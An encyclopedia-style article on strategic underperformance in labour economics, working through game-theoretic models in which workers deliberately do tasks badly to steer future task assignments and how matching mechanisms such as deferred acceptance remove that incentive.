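# Strategic underperformance when work is assigned by past output

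## What it means to hold back under output-based assignment

People sometimes do a job badly to avoid being given it again. In the newspaper column *Weaponised incompetence is the new gaslighting*, Baird recalls young colleagues who had to polish wine glasses, left streaks all over them, and never had to polish glasses again. The same thing can happen wherever a manager, firm, platform or examiner uses people's results to decide who does what next. Economists study it with game theory, which analyses choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, and with mechanism design, the study of what rules a decision-maker should set when people will respond to them in their own interest. *Holding back* here means deliberately producing less than one could on a task to change which tasks one gets later. The *planner* is whoever sets the assignment rule.

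Surveys suggest that most people have encountered something like this at work. *Trying to Look Bad at Work* (Becker and Martin, 1995) drew on the job experiences of 162 people and found five ways of making a bad impression on purpose, including cutting one's performance and working below one's potential. According to the University of Delaware's *Trying to look bad at work* (1997), the 162 were business students with past or current jobs, and 91 percent of them said they had worked with someone who did this. That figure doesn't measure how common the behaviour is, since one remembered colleague is enough for a yes, and it relies on guesses about other people's motives. It also combines different problems, because some of the colleagues wanted a transfer, while others wanted a raise or wanted to make the manager look bad.

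Experiments give more direct evidence of the motive. *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) cites job simulations in which the psychologists Kowalski and Leary found that people presented themselves unfavourably when seeming well adjusted would expose them to an onerous assignment. Fortune's *Why men weaponize strategic incompetence and how one man learned to stop* (2023) describes a similar case in an office, where a colleague claims to be hopeless at maths so that someone else does the spreadsheets. Both examples concern how people present themselves rather than what they produce. A planner can ignore what people say about themselves, but bad spreadsheets are harder to ignore, particularly if the planner has only results to go on.

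### Output, effort and ability

An *output-based assignment rule* decides who does which task from past observed output alone. In the setting of *Dynamic Assessments, Matching and Allocation of Tasks* (Ahuja and van der Schaar, 2016), there are as many workers as tasks, and every worker does one task in each period. In general, an assignment rule uses the record of everything the planner has observed so far to choose the next assignment. The record may include reports, such as a list of the tasks a worker would like. The rule is output-based if the record contains only outputs.

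Output in their model is a product:

output = productivity × effort

Productivity is the number of units a worker completes per hour on a task, and effort is the time she puts in. If worker i has productivity F(i, x) on task x and puts in effort e, she completes F(i, x) · e units. If each unit is worth g(x), she produces value F(i, x) · e · g(x). A worker may be fast at one task and slow at another.

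The planner sees a worker's output but not the ability and effort that produced it. Suppose a worker completes four units in a one-hour trial. She may be able to do four an hour and have worked the whole hour, or she may be able to do eight and have worked half of it. In the second case, a planner who takes four units an hour as her ability will underrate her by half.

*Hidden effort*, which economists call moral hazard, means that the planner sees output but not how hard the worker tried. *Hidden ability*, or adverse selection, means that the planner does not know how productive a worker is on a task. Holding back depends on both. If the planner could see effort, they could calculate productivity by dividing output by effort, at least when luck plays no part. If the planner already knew productivity, they would recognize low output as a sign of low effort, not low ability. Repeated trials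 average out luck, but if a worker holds back in every trial, the average is as misleading as a single result.

Ahuja and van der Schaar assume that even the worker does not know her productivity on a task until she has tried it. Their planner therefore starts with an *assessment phase*, trying workers on tasks before making lasting assignments. Workers are most tempted to hold back during this phase, because one bad result may permanently settle who does a task. In a small example with two workers and two tasks, the planner picks the assignment that would produce the most value if the assessment results reflected the workers' true productivity. A worker can then get the task she prefers by doing badly on the other one.

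### Holding back and ordinary shirking

Holding back and shirking both mean producing less than one could, and they can look identical to an observer. A shirker wants to save effort today, while someone who holds back may not mind the effort and may give up pay today to get a better assignment later.

The difference shows up in a simple comparison of gains and losses. Let L be the pay a worker loses now by producing less, and E the value to her of the effort she saves. Let V(low) and V(high) be what she expects her later assignments to be worth to her, pay minus effort, after low output and after high output. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. Holding back pays when

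δ · [V(low) − V(high)] > L − E

The left side is the discounted gain from the better later assignment, and the right side is the pay lost now net of the effort saved. (This way of writing the test is this reference's own, as are the numbers below.)

If L − E is negative, low effort is shirking, because it makes the worker better off immediately and she would choose it even if the planner assigned tasks at random. If L − E is positive, producing less makes her worse off today, and only a change in her later tasks can justify it. Many real cases will mix the two motives. In principle, fixing everyone's assignments in advance can separate them, since a shirker carries on as before while a worker who was only holding back returns to full effort. But a planner who does this gives up using results to find out who is good at what.

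Suppose holding back costs a worker 30 in pay and saves her effort worth 10, a net loss of 20. In return, she gets a task worth 5 more to her in every later period, starting with the next. If her discount factor is δ, the discounted gain is 5δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 the gain is 45, so she holds back. At δ = 0.8 it is exactly 20 and she is indifferent, and at any lower δ she does not hold back. Her choice also depends on how long the assignment lasts. If the planner reconsiders it after three periods, the gain at δ = 0.9 falls to about 12, which is less than the 20 she loses by holding back.

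Ahuja and van der Schaar's model is at one end of this range. Its workers care about their average payoff over an infinite future, without discounting, so losses during a finite assessment phase do not count, and any permanent improvement, however small, is worth having. In terms of lost payoff, this is about as favourable to holding back as a model can be. But a worker also has to know that a poor result will improve her assignment. That depends on how the other workers perform, and Ahuja and van der Schaar point out that she would need to know a good deal about them.

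Ji and Vong (2025), in *Task assignment as dynamic incentives*, derive a close relative of the test by asking the opposite question, when a worker will choose to make an effort. A manager has one task that nobody wants and gives it to one worker each period. There is no bonus for good work. Effort leads to a good result with probability p and shirking with a lower probability q, and shirking is worth s to the worker. He makes the effort only if

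U(good) − U(bad) ≥ (1 − δ)s / [δ(p − q)]

where U is his average payoff per period from then on, after a good or a bad result. The less closely results track effort (the smaller p − q), the bigger the difference his future has to make. The right side is always positive, so a rule that leaves him with a better future after a bad result can never get effort out of him. A manager creates exactly that situation by handing an unwanted task to whoever did it well last time.

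### When the wish to impress makes people work harder

Wanting to influence a planner's beliefs can lead people to produce more, as it does in the best-known model of this motive, from *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999). In the model, a person's performance gradually reveals their ability, and their contract does not reward output. The wage in each period depends on the output the employer expects, which is higher for someone who seems able. Good performance today therefore raises tomorrow's wage without any promise that it will, which Holmstrom describes as an "implicit contract". *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected the mathematics for the version with normally distributed ability, and the results stayed qualitatively the same.

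Economists call this motive *career concerns*. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) explains that workers make an effort when the employer's incentives and the value of a good reputation together make up for the burden of the effort, so the employer needs less direct pay to motivate them. In the test above, V(high) is larger than V(low), so the left side is negative, and a worker who produces less loses future benefits as well as pay today.

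The incentive to appear able reverses when a reputation for ability brings unwanted work. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) says workers will be reluctant to show what they can do if they expect the manager to respond with more work or a lower wage. This is the ratchet effect, the incentive to produce less now because high output leads to harder terms later. In Holmstrom's model, a reputation for ability brings a higher wage, which everyone wants. But when there are several tasks, looking good at one may bring more of it. An analyst who formats slides quickly gets more slides to format, and one who is good with clients gets more clients. An analyst who can do both but prefers client work might work hard with clients and hold back on the slides.

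If the slides paid enough extra, the analyst would have no reason to avoid them. Holding back is therefore a problem mainly where pay does not make up for the differences between tasks, because the planner cannot vary pay or does not know how much each worker dislikes each task.

The planner can also change what follows a good result. Under Ji and Vong's rule for an unwanted task, a worker who produces a good result gets a rest from the task, and a worker who produces a bad one keeps it. The rule is reversed for a task that workers want. However, they assume that all workers are equally able, so the manager loses nothing by swapping one for another. If one worker is much better than the rest at the unwanted task, relieving her for doing it well means giving it to someone worse.

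### What holding back costs

To say whether any of this matters for efficiency, one needs a measure. Ahuja and van der Schaar use *long-run revenue*, the average value produced per period once early periods no longer count:

R = limit, as T grows, of [1/(T + 1)] × (total value all workers produce in periods 0 to T)

Holding back can lower the value produced in two ways. Workers produce less during the assessment phase because they are deliberately underperforming. Afterwards, the planner may assign workers to the wrong tasks because the record of their output is false. Long-run revenue reflects only the second loss, because a finite shortfall at the start has no effect on an average over an unlimited number of periods.

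With discounting, the early loss can easily be the larger one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that holding back loses 5 units of value a period during a ten-period assessment phase and leads to an assignment that loses 2 units every period after that. At δ = 0.99, the early loss has a discounted average of about 0.5 units a period and the later loss about 1.8. At δ = 0.9, the early loss is larger, at about 3.3 compared with 0.7. Long-run revenue is therefore a sensible measure for a firm whose assignments last for years, but it would be a poor one for a platform that reassigns its workers every week.

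A wrong assignment also tends to go unnoticed. Once a worker escapes a task by deliberately doing it badly, she produces no more output on it that could contradict her record, so the mistake persists unless the planner tries her on the task again.

Long-run revenue, which Ahuja and van der Schaar treat as the measure of social welfare, also leaves out workers' cost of effort. If a worker escapes a task she hates and output drops slightly, revenue falls even if her relief is worth more than the lost output. A fall in revenue is therefore bad for the planner, but not always for everyone taken together.

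The first case below has two workers and two tasks. Later cases cover a matching mechanism that also uses workers' stated preferences, and rules that make the next assignment a reward. Evidence from practice and the laboratory follows, covering Soviet job transfers, emergency physicians, adaptive tests, an experiment on choosing teammates, and a reform of child-protection casework.

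## Two workers and two tasks: how one worker gains by doing badly

Appendix H of Ahuja and van der Schaar's *Dynamic Matching and Allocation of Tasks* (2016), a later version of their paper on assessment phases, contains an example with two workers and two tasks that shows how holding back works. Worker 1 can complete six units of either task, while worker 2 can complete five units of task 1 or four of task 2. Both workers find task 2 more tiring.

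| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1's output at full effort | 6 | 6 |
| Worker 2's output at full effort | 5 | 4 |
| Cost of full effort to a worker | 1 | 2 |
| Value of one unit | 1.5 | 1 |

The appendix gives no values for the units. The 1.5 and 1 in the last row are this reference's own, and so are all the totals and thresholds below. (A related example in the same paper values its tasks at 2 and 1, but with these productivities those values would make the two possible assignments exactly equal.)

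After trying each worker on each task, the planner chooses the assignment with the higher total value. If both workers always make full effort, the totals are:

- worker 1 on task 1 and worker 2 on task 2: 6 × 1.5 + 4 × 1 = 13
- worker 1 on task 2 and worker 2 on task 1: 6 × 1 + 5 × 1.5 = 13.5

So the planner sends worker 1 to task 2. She is better than worker 2 at both tasks, but her lead is worth more on task 2 (two units, worth 2) than on task 1 (one unit, worth 1.5). She also has a comparative advantage in task 2, because she is 1.5 times as productive as worker 2 there and 1.2 times as productive on task 1.

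### Doing badly on task 2

Both workers prefer task 1. In the appendix, worker 1 gets it by making full effort on task 1 and none on task 2. The planner then sees a total of 13 for the assignment worker 1 wants and only 7.5 for the other, and permanently gives her task 1.

She doesn't have to produce zero. If she produces y units on task 2, the planner compares 13 with y + 7.5, so any output under 5.5 units is enough to change who does which task from then on. That is little more than half a unit below the six she could produce.

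Promotions can create the same problem. DeVaro and Gürtler (2020), in *Strategic shirking in competitive labor markets*, give the example of police officers and teachers who are passed over for promotion because they do their current jobs so well that they seem indispensable. An officer who wants to be police chief might do better to underperform at traffic stops and arrests and put the effort into leadership tasks. DeVaro and Gürtler call this "strategic shirking" and find that it does not occur in equilibrium when jobs have only one task. With only one task, doing badly makes a worker look worse for every job. Worker 1 benefits because the planner compares her results across two tasks.

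### Who gains and who loses

How much worker 1 gains depends on pay. In the paper's main model, pay rises with the square of output:

pay = (value of one unit) × output² / 12

The factor of 1/12 is the highest the model allows with these productivities. With any higher factor, the planner would keep less from a worker who completed six units than from one who completed slightly fewer. Applying this pay rule to the Appendix H workers is again this reference's addition.

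On task 1, worker 1 earns 1.5 × 36 / 12 = 4.5 and her effort costs 1, so she is left with 3.5. On task 2, she earns 3 and her effort costs 2, which leaves 1. Task 1 is therefore worth 2.5 more to her each period than task 2, with 1.5 coming from higher pay and 1 from lower effort costs.

Worker 2 is left with 2.125 on task 1. On task 2, full effort would earn her 1.33 and cost her 2, a loss of 0.67. Working half the time wouldn't help, because half the output earns only a quarter of the pay. So if the planner puts her on task 2, she does no work.

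| Per period | Worker 1 on task 2, worker 2 on task 1 | Worker 1 on task 1, worker 2 idle on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value produced | 13.5 | 9 |
| Worker 1, pay minus effort | 1 | 3.5 |
| Worker 2, pay minus effort | 2.125 | 0 |
| Planner, value minus pay | 7.375 | 4.5 |
| Value produced minus effort | 10.5 | 8 |

Long-run revenue falls from 13.5 to 9 a period. The planner expected 13, because worker 2 completed four units when the planner tried her on task 2. The wrong match alone would have reduced revenue by only 0.5. The other 4 is lost to ordinary shirking, because worker 2 has no reason to work on the task she ends up with. Worker 1 caused this shirking by holding back, but the planner may well blame worker 2, whose output has visibly collapsed.

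The lost output outweighs worker 1's relief at escaping task 2. Even after counting the effort both workers save, the three of them together are worse off by 2.5 a period.

### Worker 2's counter-move

Worker 2 loses 2.125 a period, so she has good reason to resist. She is already at full effort on task 1. Her only remaining option is to do badly on task 2 as well, so that the planner no longer wants her there.

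Suppose worker 1 produces y units on task 2 and worker 2 produces z. The planner gives task 1 to worker 1 when

9 + z > y + 7.5, or in other words when y < z + 1.5

When worker 2 does her best, z is 4 and the threshold is 5.5, as found above. If worker 1 produces 5 units, worker 2 can get task 1 back by producing fewer than 3.5. Worker 1 can respond by producing even less, and worker 2 can do the same. But worker 2's output can't fall below zero, so she can't get task 1 back once worker 1 produces fewer than 1.5 units. If worker 1 produces nothing on task 2, as in the appendix, worker 1 keeps task 1 whatever worker 2 does.

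If both workers produce nothing on task 2, the planner can compare only their task 1 results, 9 against 7.5, and gives task 1 to worker 1, who did better. Her lead of 1.5 is the margin in the formula. By holding back, the two workers deprive the planner of the information about task 2 that made it worth sending worker 1 there.

The lower threshold is probably the one that matters in practice. Under the paper's pay rule, worker 2 loses money by working on task 2 even during the assessment phase. If she considers only today's pay and not the later assignment, she will produce nothing when the planner tries her on it. Then z is 0 from the start, and worker 1 gets task 1 only if she produces fewer than 1.5 units on task 2.

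The same is true if the planner keeps updating the record after the assessment phase. Suppose worker 1 produced 5 units on task 2 and got task 1. Worker 2 then idles on task 2, and the total for the current assignment falls from 13 to 9. The total for the other assignment is still 12.5, so the planner swaps the workers back. If worker 1 had produced nothing on task 2, the total for the other assignment would be only 7.5 and she would keep task 1.

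### When worker 1 and the planner want different things

Worker 1 has a reason to hold back only because the planner wants her on a task she doesn't want. Whether that is so depends on what the tasks are worth. Keep the value of a unit of task 2 at 1 and let a unit of task 1 be worth v. At full effort, the planner prefers to have worker 1 on task 2 when

6 + 5v > 6v + 4, which means v < 2

When v is above 2, worker 1 gets task 1 without holding back. At v = 3, the totals are 22 with her on task 1 and 21 with her on task 2. But worker 2 can now gain by holding back, because she would get task 1 if she produced fewer than 3 units on task 2. Worker 1 can prevent this by idling on task 2 herself. A planner might therefore see poor results on task 2 from both workers, even though each gets the same task she would have gotten if both had worked at full effort.

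There is a conflict only if worker 1 prefers task 1, which sets a lower limit on v. If v is at least 1, task 1 pays her at least as well as task 2 and takes less effort, so she prefers it whatever the factor in the pay rule, provided the task is worth doing at all. There is therefore always a conflict when v is between 1 and 2. With the factor at 1/12, she prefers task 1 down to v = 2/3. Below that she prefers task 2, which the planner also wants her to do, so she has no reason to hold back.

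The limit of 2 assumes that both workers keep working fully after being assigned. Under the pay rule, worker 2 won't work on task 2, so assigning her to it produces only 6v in total. A planner who foresaw this would want worker 1 on task 2 for any v below 6. Results from an assessment phase can therefore mislead a planner even when nobody holds back during it, if workers later have less reason to make an effort.

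Workers' preferences can also lead to a bad division of tasks when there is no planner to mislead. *Teamwork Frictions in the Ricardian Production Framework* (Palacios-Huerta, Steinberg and Volij, 2025) models teams whose members each decide how to spread their effort over many tasks. A member may value his own contribution at more or less than it is worth to the team. When two members together overrate their contributions, they both work on some of the same tasks. When they together underrate them, there are many outcomes in which neither could do better by changing only his own effort, and in many of these they specialize in tasks that the other should be doing. Nobody in these teams conceals any ability, so a planner who finds people working against their comparative advantage can't treat that alone as evidence that someone held back.

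### What worker 1 needs to know

In the example as it stands, worker 1 needs little of the information about her rival that Ahuja and van der Schaar have in mind. Lower output on task 2 can only make the planner less willing to put her there, and losses during the assessment phase don't count in their model. So if she is sure that she prefers task 1, producing nothing on task 2 can't hurt her, even if she knows nothing about worker 2.

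Small changes to the example make the information more important. Suppose worker 2 could complete five units of task 2 instead of four. If she showed her full ability, the planner would put worker 1 on task 1 anyway (14 against 13.5), and worker 1 would gain nothing by holding back. Suppose instead that worker 2 could complete seven units of task 1 rather than five. Worker 1 could still get task 1 by producing under 2.5 units on task 2, but only if worker 2 did her best on task 2. If worker 2 also idled on task 2, the planner would give task 1 to worker 2 whatever worker 1 did.

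With three tasks, holding back can backfire. Suppose the planner's records show these values at full effort (the numbers are again this reference's own):

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Worker 2 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The best assignment puts worker 1 on task 2, worker 2 on task 1 and worker 3 on task 3, for a total of 25. If worker 1 produces nothing on task 2 in the hope of getting task 1, the planner's best option is to move her to task 3, for a total of 24. Putting her on task 1 would give only 17, because worker 2 is so much better at it. If she hates task 3 most, she has made things worse for herself. To predict this, she would have to know roughly how good both of her colleagues are.

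She also has to know which task she prefers, and she may have to try both to find out. If the planner tries her on task 1 first, she learns that it leaves her with 3.5. If no one can complete more than six units, task 2 leaves a worker with at most 1, so she can idle on it without finding out how good she is at it. If the planner starts with task 2, she has to decide whether to idle before she knows how good she is at task 1. If she then completes fewer than four units of task 1, she would have been better off on task 2. Trying workers on the unpopular task first therefore makes holding back riskier, but only if they get a single trial on each task.

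### How patient she has to be

If worker 1 discounts the future, her losses during the assessment phase count too. By idling through one period on task 2, she gives up 3 in pay and saves effort worth 2, so she loses 1. If she then has task 1 permanently, she gains 2.5 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, holding back pays when

2.5δ / (1 − δ) > 1, which means δ > 2/7, or about 0.29

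Almost anyone is that patient. Even if the planner reconsidered the assignment after a single period, she would need a δ of only 0.4.

Worker 1 loses more by idling when the assessment phase is longer. If the planner tries her on task 2 for ten periods in a row and she has to idle through all of them, she loses 1 in each period before she gains anything, so idling is worthwhile only if her δ is above about 0.88. But the planner also loses more output in longer trials, since worker 1 produces nothing in any of them.

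Worker 1 benefits from knowing exactly how much worker 2 will produce. If she knows that worker 2 will produce four units on task 2, she can stop just short of 5.5 and lose only a fraction of what she would lose by idling. But this leaves her open to the counter-move, whereas idling is safe.

A bad record can also lower the offers she gets from other firms, on top of the pay she loses during the trial. In DeVaro and Gürtler's model, other firms bid for workers based on what they know about each worker's ability. Strategic shirking occurs in the model only if the current employer can observe performance on at least one task better than those firms can. Holding back should therefore be less of a problem for a salesperson whose results the whole industry can see than for an analyst whose work only her employer sees.

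### Paying more for the worse task

The planner could make task 2 as attractive to worker 1 as task 1 by paying her 5.5 instead of 3 for six units of it. She would then net 3.5 on either task, and slightly more than 5.5 would make her prefer task 2. Worker 2 would still prefer task 1, because she would net only 0.44 from four units of task 2 at the higher rate.

The planner gains very little from this, keeping 4.875 after paying both workers, compared with 4.5 if worker 1 holds back. If worker 1 needed another 0.4 to accept task 2, the planner would do better to put up with the lost output.

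Cutting the pay for task 1 is much cheaper. If the planner lowered the factor on task 1 from 1/12 to 1/27, worker 1 would be left with 1 on either task. Worker 2 would be left with 0.39 on task 1 and would still prefer it to idling on task 2. The planner would keep about 9.1. The workers in the example have nowhere else to go, but at a firm where they did, the cut would give both less reason to stay, and the planner might lose one or both of them.

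To set either rate, the planner has to know each worker's tastes and productivity, but a planner who knew everyone's productivity wouldn't need an assessment phase. So pay is most useful when everyone roughly agrees on how unpleasant each task is. Ahuja and van der Schaar instead propose a mechanism in which workers also report which tasks they would like.

### Changing what follows a bad result

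The planner can also stop excusing workers from task 2 when they do it badly. In DeVaro and Gürtler (2016), *Strategic Shirking*, workers overperform on tasks they like and underperform on tasks they dislike to influence their later assignments. A firm that foresees this may commit to giving workers several tasks in future instead of letting them specialize, since workers underperform in order to specialize in the task they prefer.

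In the example, the planner could have the two workers swap tasks every period, whatever they produce. At full effort, revenue would alternate between 13.5 and 13, averaging 13.25, so giving up specialization would cost only 0.25 a period. But under the paper's pay rule, worker 2 would idle whenever it was her turn on task 2, and revenue would average 11.25, still well above 9.

The commitment may not last, however. DeVaro and Gürtler show that a firm finds it harder to commit credibly to multitasking when future product prices are uncertain. The example suggests why. If a unit of task 1 rose in value from 1.5 to 5, the two full-effort assignments would be worth 34 and 31, and swapping would yield 1.5 less a period than the better one. A planner who had promised to keep swapping would then be much more tempted to stop.

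Ji and Vong's rule for an unwanted task solves the problem of worker 2's idle turns, because a worker leaves the task only after a good result. Suppose the planner counts four or more units of task 2 as good. Worker 1 completes six, which gives her the highest payoff, and moves to task 1. Worker 2 then chooses between idling on task 2 indefinitely and accepting a loss of 0.67 for one period to get 2.125 in the next. She works if her δ is above about 0.31. Average revenue is then 13.25, close to the 13.5 the planner could get if neither worker deliberately underperformed.

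This depends on setting the right standard. If the planner demanded five units, worker 2 could never leave task 2 and would stop trying, and revenue would fall back to 9. One standard would suit all of Ji and Vong's workers because they are equally able. In the Appendix H example, though, the planner has to know what worker 2 can do, which is part of what the assessment phase was supposed to reveal.

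Requiring both workers to reach the same minimum on task 2 before they can have task 1 does not solve the problem here. Worker 2 can complete at most four units of task 2, so a higher minimum would shut her out of task 1. But with a minimum of four, worker 1 can produce exactly four units, meet the requirement and still be well below the 5.5 at which the planner would send her to task 2. The rule even protects worker 1 from the counter-move, because worker 2 must now also produce four units to be considered for task 1. A rule of this general kind can help in some other settings. DeVaro and Gürtler (2016), in *Strategic Shirking in Promotion Tournaments*, find that a firm can sometimes reduce the problem with a promotion rule that asks for more balanced performance across tasks than productivity alone would justify.

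## A matching mechanism that also asks workers what they want

Worker 1 did badly on task 2 because that was her only way of turning it down. Ahuja and van der Schaar give workers a better way. In their mechanism, "first impression is the last impression", workers list the tasks in order of preference, and output decides only who gets a task that several workers want. Each task belongs to a client, who pays the worker and keeps the rest of the value she produces. The planner runs the mechanism for all the clients, in three phases:

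1. *Assessment.* Every worker tries every task once. With ten workers and ten tasks, this takes ten periods.
2. *Matching.* Each worker submits her list. The planner writes a list for each client, ranking the workers by their output on that client's task. An algorithm called deferred acceptance turns the lists into a match.
3. *Work.* Everyone keeps the same task from then on, and decides in each period how hard to work.

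Nothing a worker does in the third phase can change her task, so she can't get a better one by holding back, though she might still shirk. The mechanism therefore has to keep her honest only during the trials and when she writes her list.

### How deferred acceptance works

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the algorithm in 1962. In the version relevant here, workers propose to clients. Each worker first proposes to the client at the top of her list. Each client compares its new proposals with any worker it is already keeping, keeps the one it ranks highest, and rejects the others. Each rejected worker then proposes to the next client on her list. The match is final when there are no more rejections.

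The three-task example in the previous section shows why it helps that clients wait before committing. Worker 1 wanted task 1, and when she idled on task 2 to get it, the planner moved her to task 3 instead. Suppose now that she lists the tasks in the order 1, 2, 3. Worker 2 also likes task 1 best, and worker 3's order is 2, 3, 1. (These lists are this reference's own.)

| Round | Proposals | What the clients do |
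|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers 1 and 2 to client 1, worker 3 to client 2 | Client 1 keeps worker 2 and rejects worker 1. Client 2 keeps worker 3 for now. |
| 2 | Worker 1 to client 2 | Client 2 prefers worker 1 and rejects worker 3. |
| 3 | Worker 3 to client 3 | Client 3 keeps worker 3. |

This is the assignment worth 25, the best one available. Worker 1 didn't get task 1, but she was no worse off for asking. If clients had to commit in the first round, worker 3 would have taken task 2 before worker 1 could ask for it, and worker 1 would have ended up on task 3. Under that rule, she would have been better off pretending that task 2 was her favourite.

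Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching, which means that no worker and client would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. If a worker prefers another client's task to her own, she has already proposed to that client, which rejected her for a worker it ranked higher. Clients replace a worker only with one they rank higher, so that client still prefers the worker it has.

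### Why holding back no longer helps

Giving full effort in the trials and submitting an honest list is a *weakly dominant* strategy. Whatever the other workers do, a worker can't get a better task by behaving differently, though she may sometimes get an equally good one.

A standard theorem about deferred acceptance shows that when workers propose, none of them can get a task she likes better by misstating her preferences, so she has no reason to submit a dishonest list. But the theorem assumes the clients' lists are fixed, and a worker can change those by doing badly in a trial. Showing that holding back doesn't help either requires a further argument.

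Suppose a worker holds back in some of the trials, submits any list and gets task y. With the same output, she would still have got y if she had put it at the top of her list, because the old match would still be stable and deferred acceptance gives each proposing worker the best task she has in any stable match. Now suppose she keeps y at the top and makes full effort in every trial. Her result on y can only move her up that client's list, and her better results on other tasks change nothing because she proposes to client y first and never needs to propose to anyone else. So she still gets y. If she then replaces this list with her honest one, by the theorem she gets y or something she likes better.

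She can therefore avoid a task she dislikes by ranking it low, as long as another client will take her. If none will, doing badly in the trial wouldn't have helped her avoid it. She reaches the last task on her list only after every other client has rejected her, and by then each of them is keeping another worker. With as many workers as tasks, nobody else is left for the last one, so she gets it.

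Full effort also benefits a worker because, if she idles through a trial, she may not find out that she would have earned more on that task than on the one she ranked first.

The argument covers only the task a worker ends up with, not what she earns or loses during the trials. That is enough in *Dynamic Matching and Allocation of Tasks*, where workers are "extremely patient" and losses during the trials don't count. A less patient worker might idle in a trial because it pays too little, as worker 2's trial on task 2 does. The argument also assumes the other workers' lists are fixed. If those workers could see her results before writing their lists, she might have a reason to influence what they write.

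### What the pay rule does

The mechanism also needs a pay rule that makes clients want the workers with the highest output. Under the quadratic rule from the previous section, a client whose task is worth g per unit pays g × output² / 12.

For the worker, doubling her output quadruples her pay but only doubles the cost of her effort. If any effort is worth making, full effort is therefore best, and otherwise she does nothing. When full effort costs her c, she works if

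productivity ≥ √(12c / g)

On task 1 in the two-worker example, that means at least 2.8 units. On task 2, which is more tiring and less valuable, it means at least 4.9. Worker 2 can complete only four units of task 2, so she idles on it.

The client pays out a growing share of the value as output rises, from a third at four units to half at six. If a unit is worth 1, the client keeps 2.67 from a worker who completes four units, 2.92 from one who completes five and 3 from one who completes six. Ranking workers by output therefore reflects what clients want, but clients only slightly prefer a very good worker to a good one, and giving one client a slightly better worker can leave another client much worse off.

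### What the theorems promise

One of Ahuja and van der Schaar's results is that the equilibrium is unique. This matters because a game may have several equilibria, which are combinations of choices where nobody can do better by changing only their own. Suppose Ann prefers task 1 and Bea prefers task 2, but client 1 ranks Bea first and client 2 ranks Ann first. If both list their preferences honestly, each gets the task she wants. But suppose each asks for the task she likes less, expecting the other to do the same. Ann then gets task 2 and Bea gets task 1, and neither can do better by changing only her own list, because the client she wants prefers the worker it already has.

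A uniqueness result therefore needs an assumption that excludes such cases. One assumption that works is that workers never submit a list when another would serve them at least as well in every case and better in some. Another is that all clients rank the workers in the same order when everyone does their best. The top worker can then always secure her favourite task, the second her favourite of the rest, and so on. Either assumption must be combined with the condition that nobody is indifferent between two options, because different ways of breaking ties can produce different matches.

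The equilibrium is also *long-run coalitionally stable*, meaning that no group of workers and clients can gain by departing from it together. This is a stronger condition than a stable matching because it also covers agreements about how hard to work in the trials and what to put on the lists. Payoffs are again long-run averages, so gains made only during the assessment phase do not count.

The revenue results are weaker than they may look. One of them guarantees that the mechanism earns a share of the highest possible long-run revenue, but that share is a probability raised to the power of the number of workers. If the probability is 0.9, the guaranteed share is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, with ten workers and about half of one percent with 50. To guarantee 90 percent with 100 workers, the probability would have to be about 0.999.

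Actual revenue may be far higher than this. A guarantee of this form can arise from counting only the cases in which every worker meets some condition, such as being productive enough to find full effort worthwhile. If nine workers out of ten meet it, the firm still gets what those nine produce. If each worker who doesn't meet it reduces revenue only by their own output, the expected loss is closer to 10 percent than 65 percent. But the expectation of good results then rests on this rough calculation, because the theorem guarantees very little for a large workforce.

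The mechanism's pay rule is also the best within a family of pay rules. Revenue includes everything the workers produce, even the part they receive as pay, so more generous pay raises revenue whenever it persuades someone to work. Pay can only rise so far, because clients must still prefer higher output after paying for it. A bonus for one particular task falls outside this family and can do better, as the two-worker example below shows.

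### The assumption behind the revenue results

Both revenue results assume that each worker is equally productive on every task. This removes the conflict between worker 1 and the planner.

Suppose one worker can complete six units of any task and another can complete four. Tasks 1 and 2 are equally tiring but worth 1.5 and 1 per unit. Assigning the better worker to task 1 yields revenue of 9 + 4 = 13, while the reverse yields 6 + 6 = 12. Revenue is highest when the best worker has the most valuable task, the second best has the next most valuable, and so on. This is called assortative matching. The most valuable task also pays the most, so every worker wants it, and every client ranks the best worker first. Deferred acceptance therefore gives the best worker the most valuable task, as the planner would like.

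In this setting nobody has a comparative advantage in a less valuable task. The better worker gets what she wants by doing her best. The other worker might try to change the outcome by doing badly on task 2. This would work if the planner took each result at face value, because the planner would see 9 for the right assignment and 12 for the wrong one. But a planner who knows that each worker is equally productive on every task would notice the discrepancy when she completed four units of task 1 and none of task 2. If she did equally badly on both tasks, the planner would still rank her second.

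A much simpler rule would also work here. The planner could try everyone on a single task, rank them by output and hand out the tasks in order of value. No one would gain by holding back, because a lower rank would mean a worse-paid task, and the planner wouldn't need to ask anyone what they wanted. Ahuja and van der Schaar have proved the mechanism efficient in a setting where an output-based rule would do just as well. Their argument for honest effort applies much more widely, including to workers with different strengths, but their revenue guarantee doesn't extend to those cases.

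### What the trials are worth by themselves

The mechanism tests people before assigning them and removes their reason to underperform. Comparing it with a planner who assigns people without seeing them work would not separate these two benefits.

Trying people out can be worth a great deal even when nobody behaves strategically. A planner who starts with the same beliefs about every worker can do no better than assign them at random. Suppose abilities and task values are independent of each other and both follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. Sorting the workers by ability then raises the expected value produced by about 71 percent with 10 workers and 95 percent with 100. If both are instead spread evenly between zero and a maximum, sorting adds 27 percent with 10 workers and 33 percent with 100. (These calculations are this reference's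 own and assume that everyone always makes full effort.)

A test that isolates the benefit of asking for preferences would have to give a rival planner the same number of trials, let that planner choose the assignment with the highest apparent value, and let workers hold back whenever it helped them. Any difference would then come from the mechanism rather than the trials.

### Running the mechanism on the two workers

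The two-worker example has what the revenue results rule out, since worker 1 has a comparative advantage in the task she wants to avoid.

In the trials, worker 1 produces more than worker 2 on both tasks, so both clients rank her first. Both workers prefer task 1 and put it at the top of their lists.

Both workers propose to client 1, who keeps worker 1. Worker 2 then proposes to client 2, who has no other proposal and accepts. In the third phase, worker 2 idles, and revenue is 9 a period instead of 13.5.

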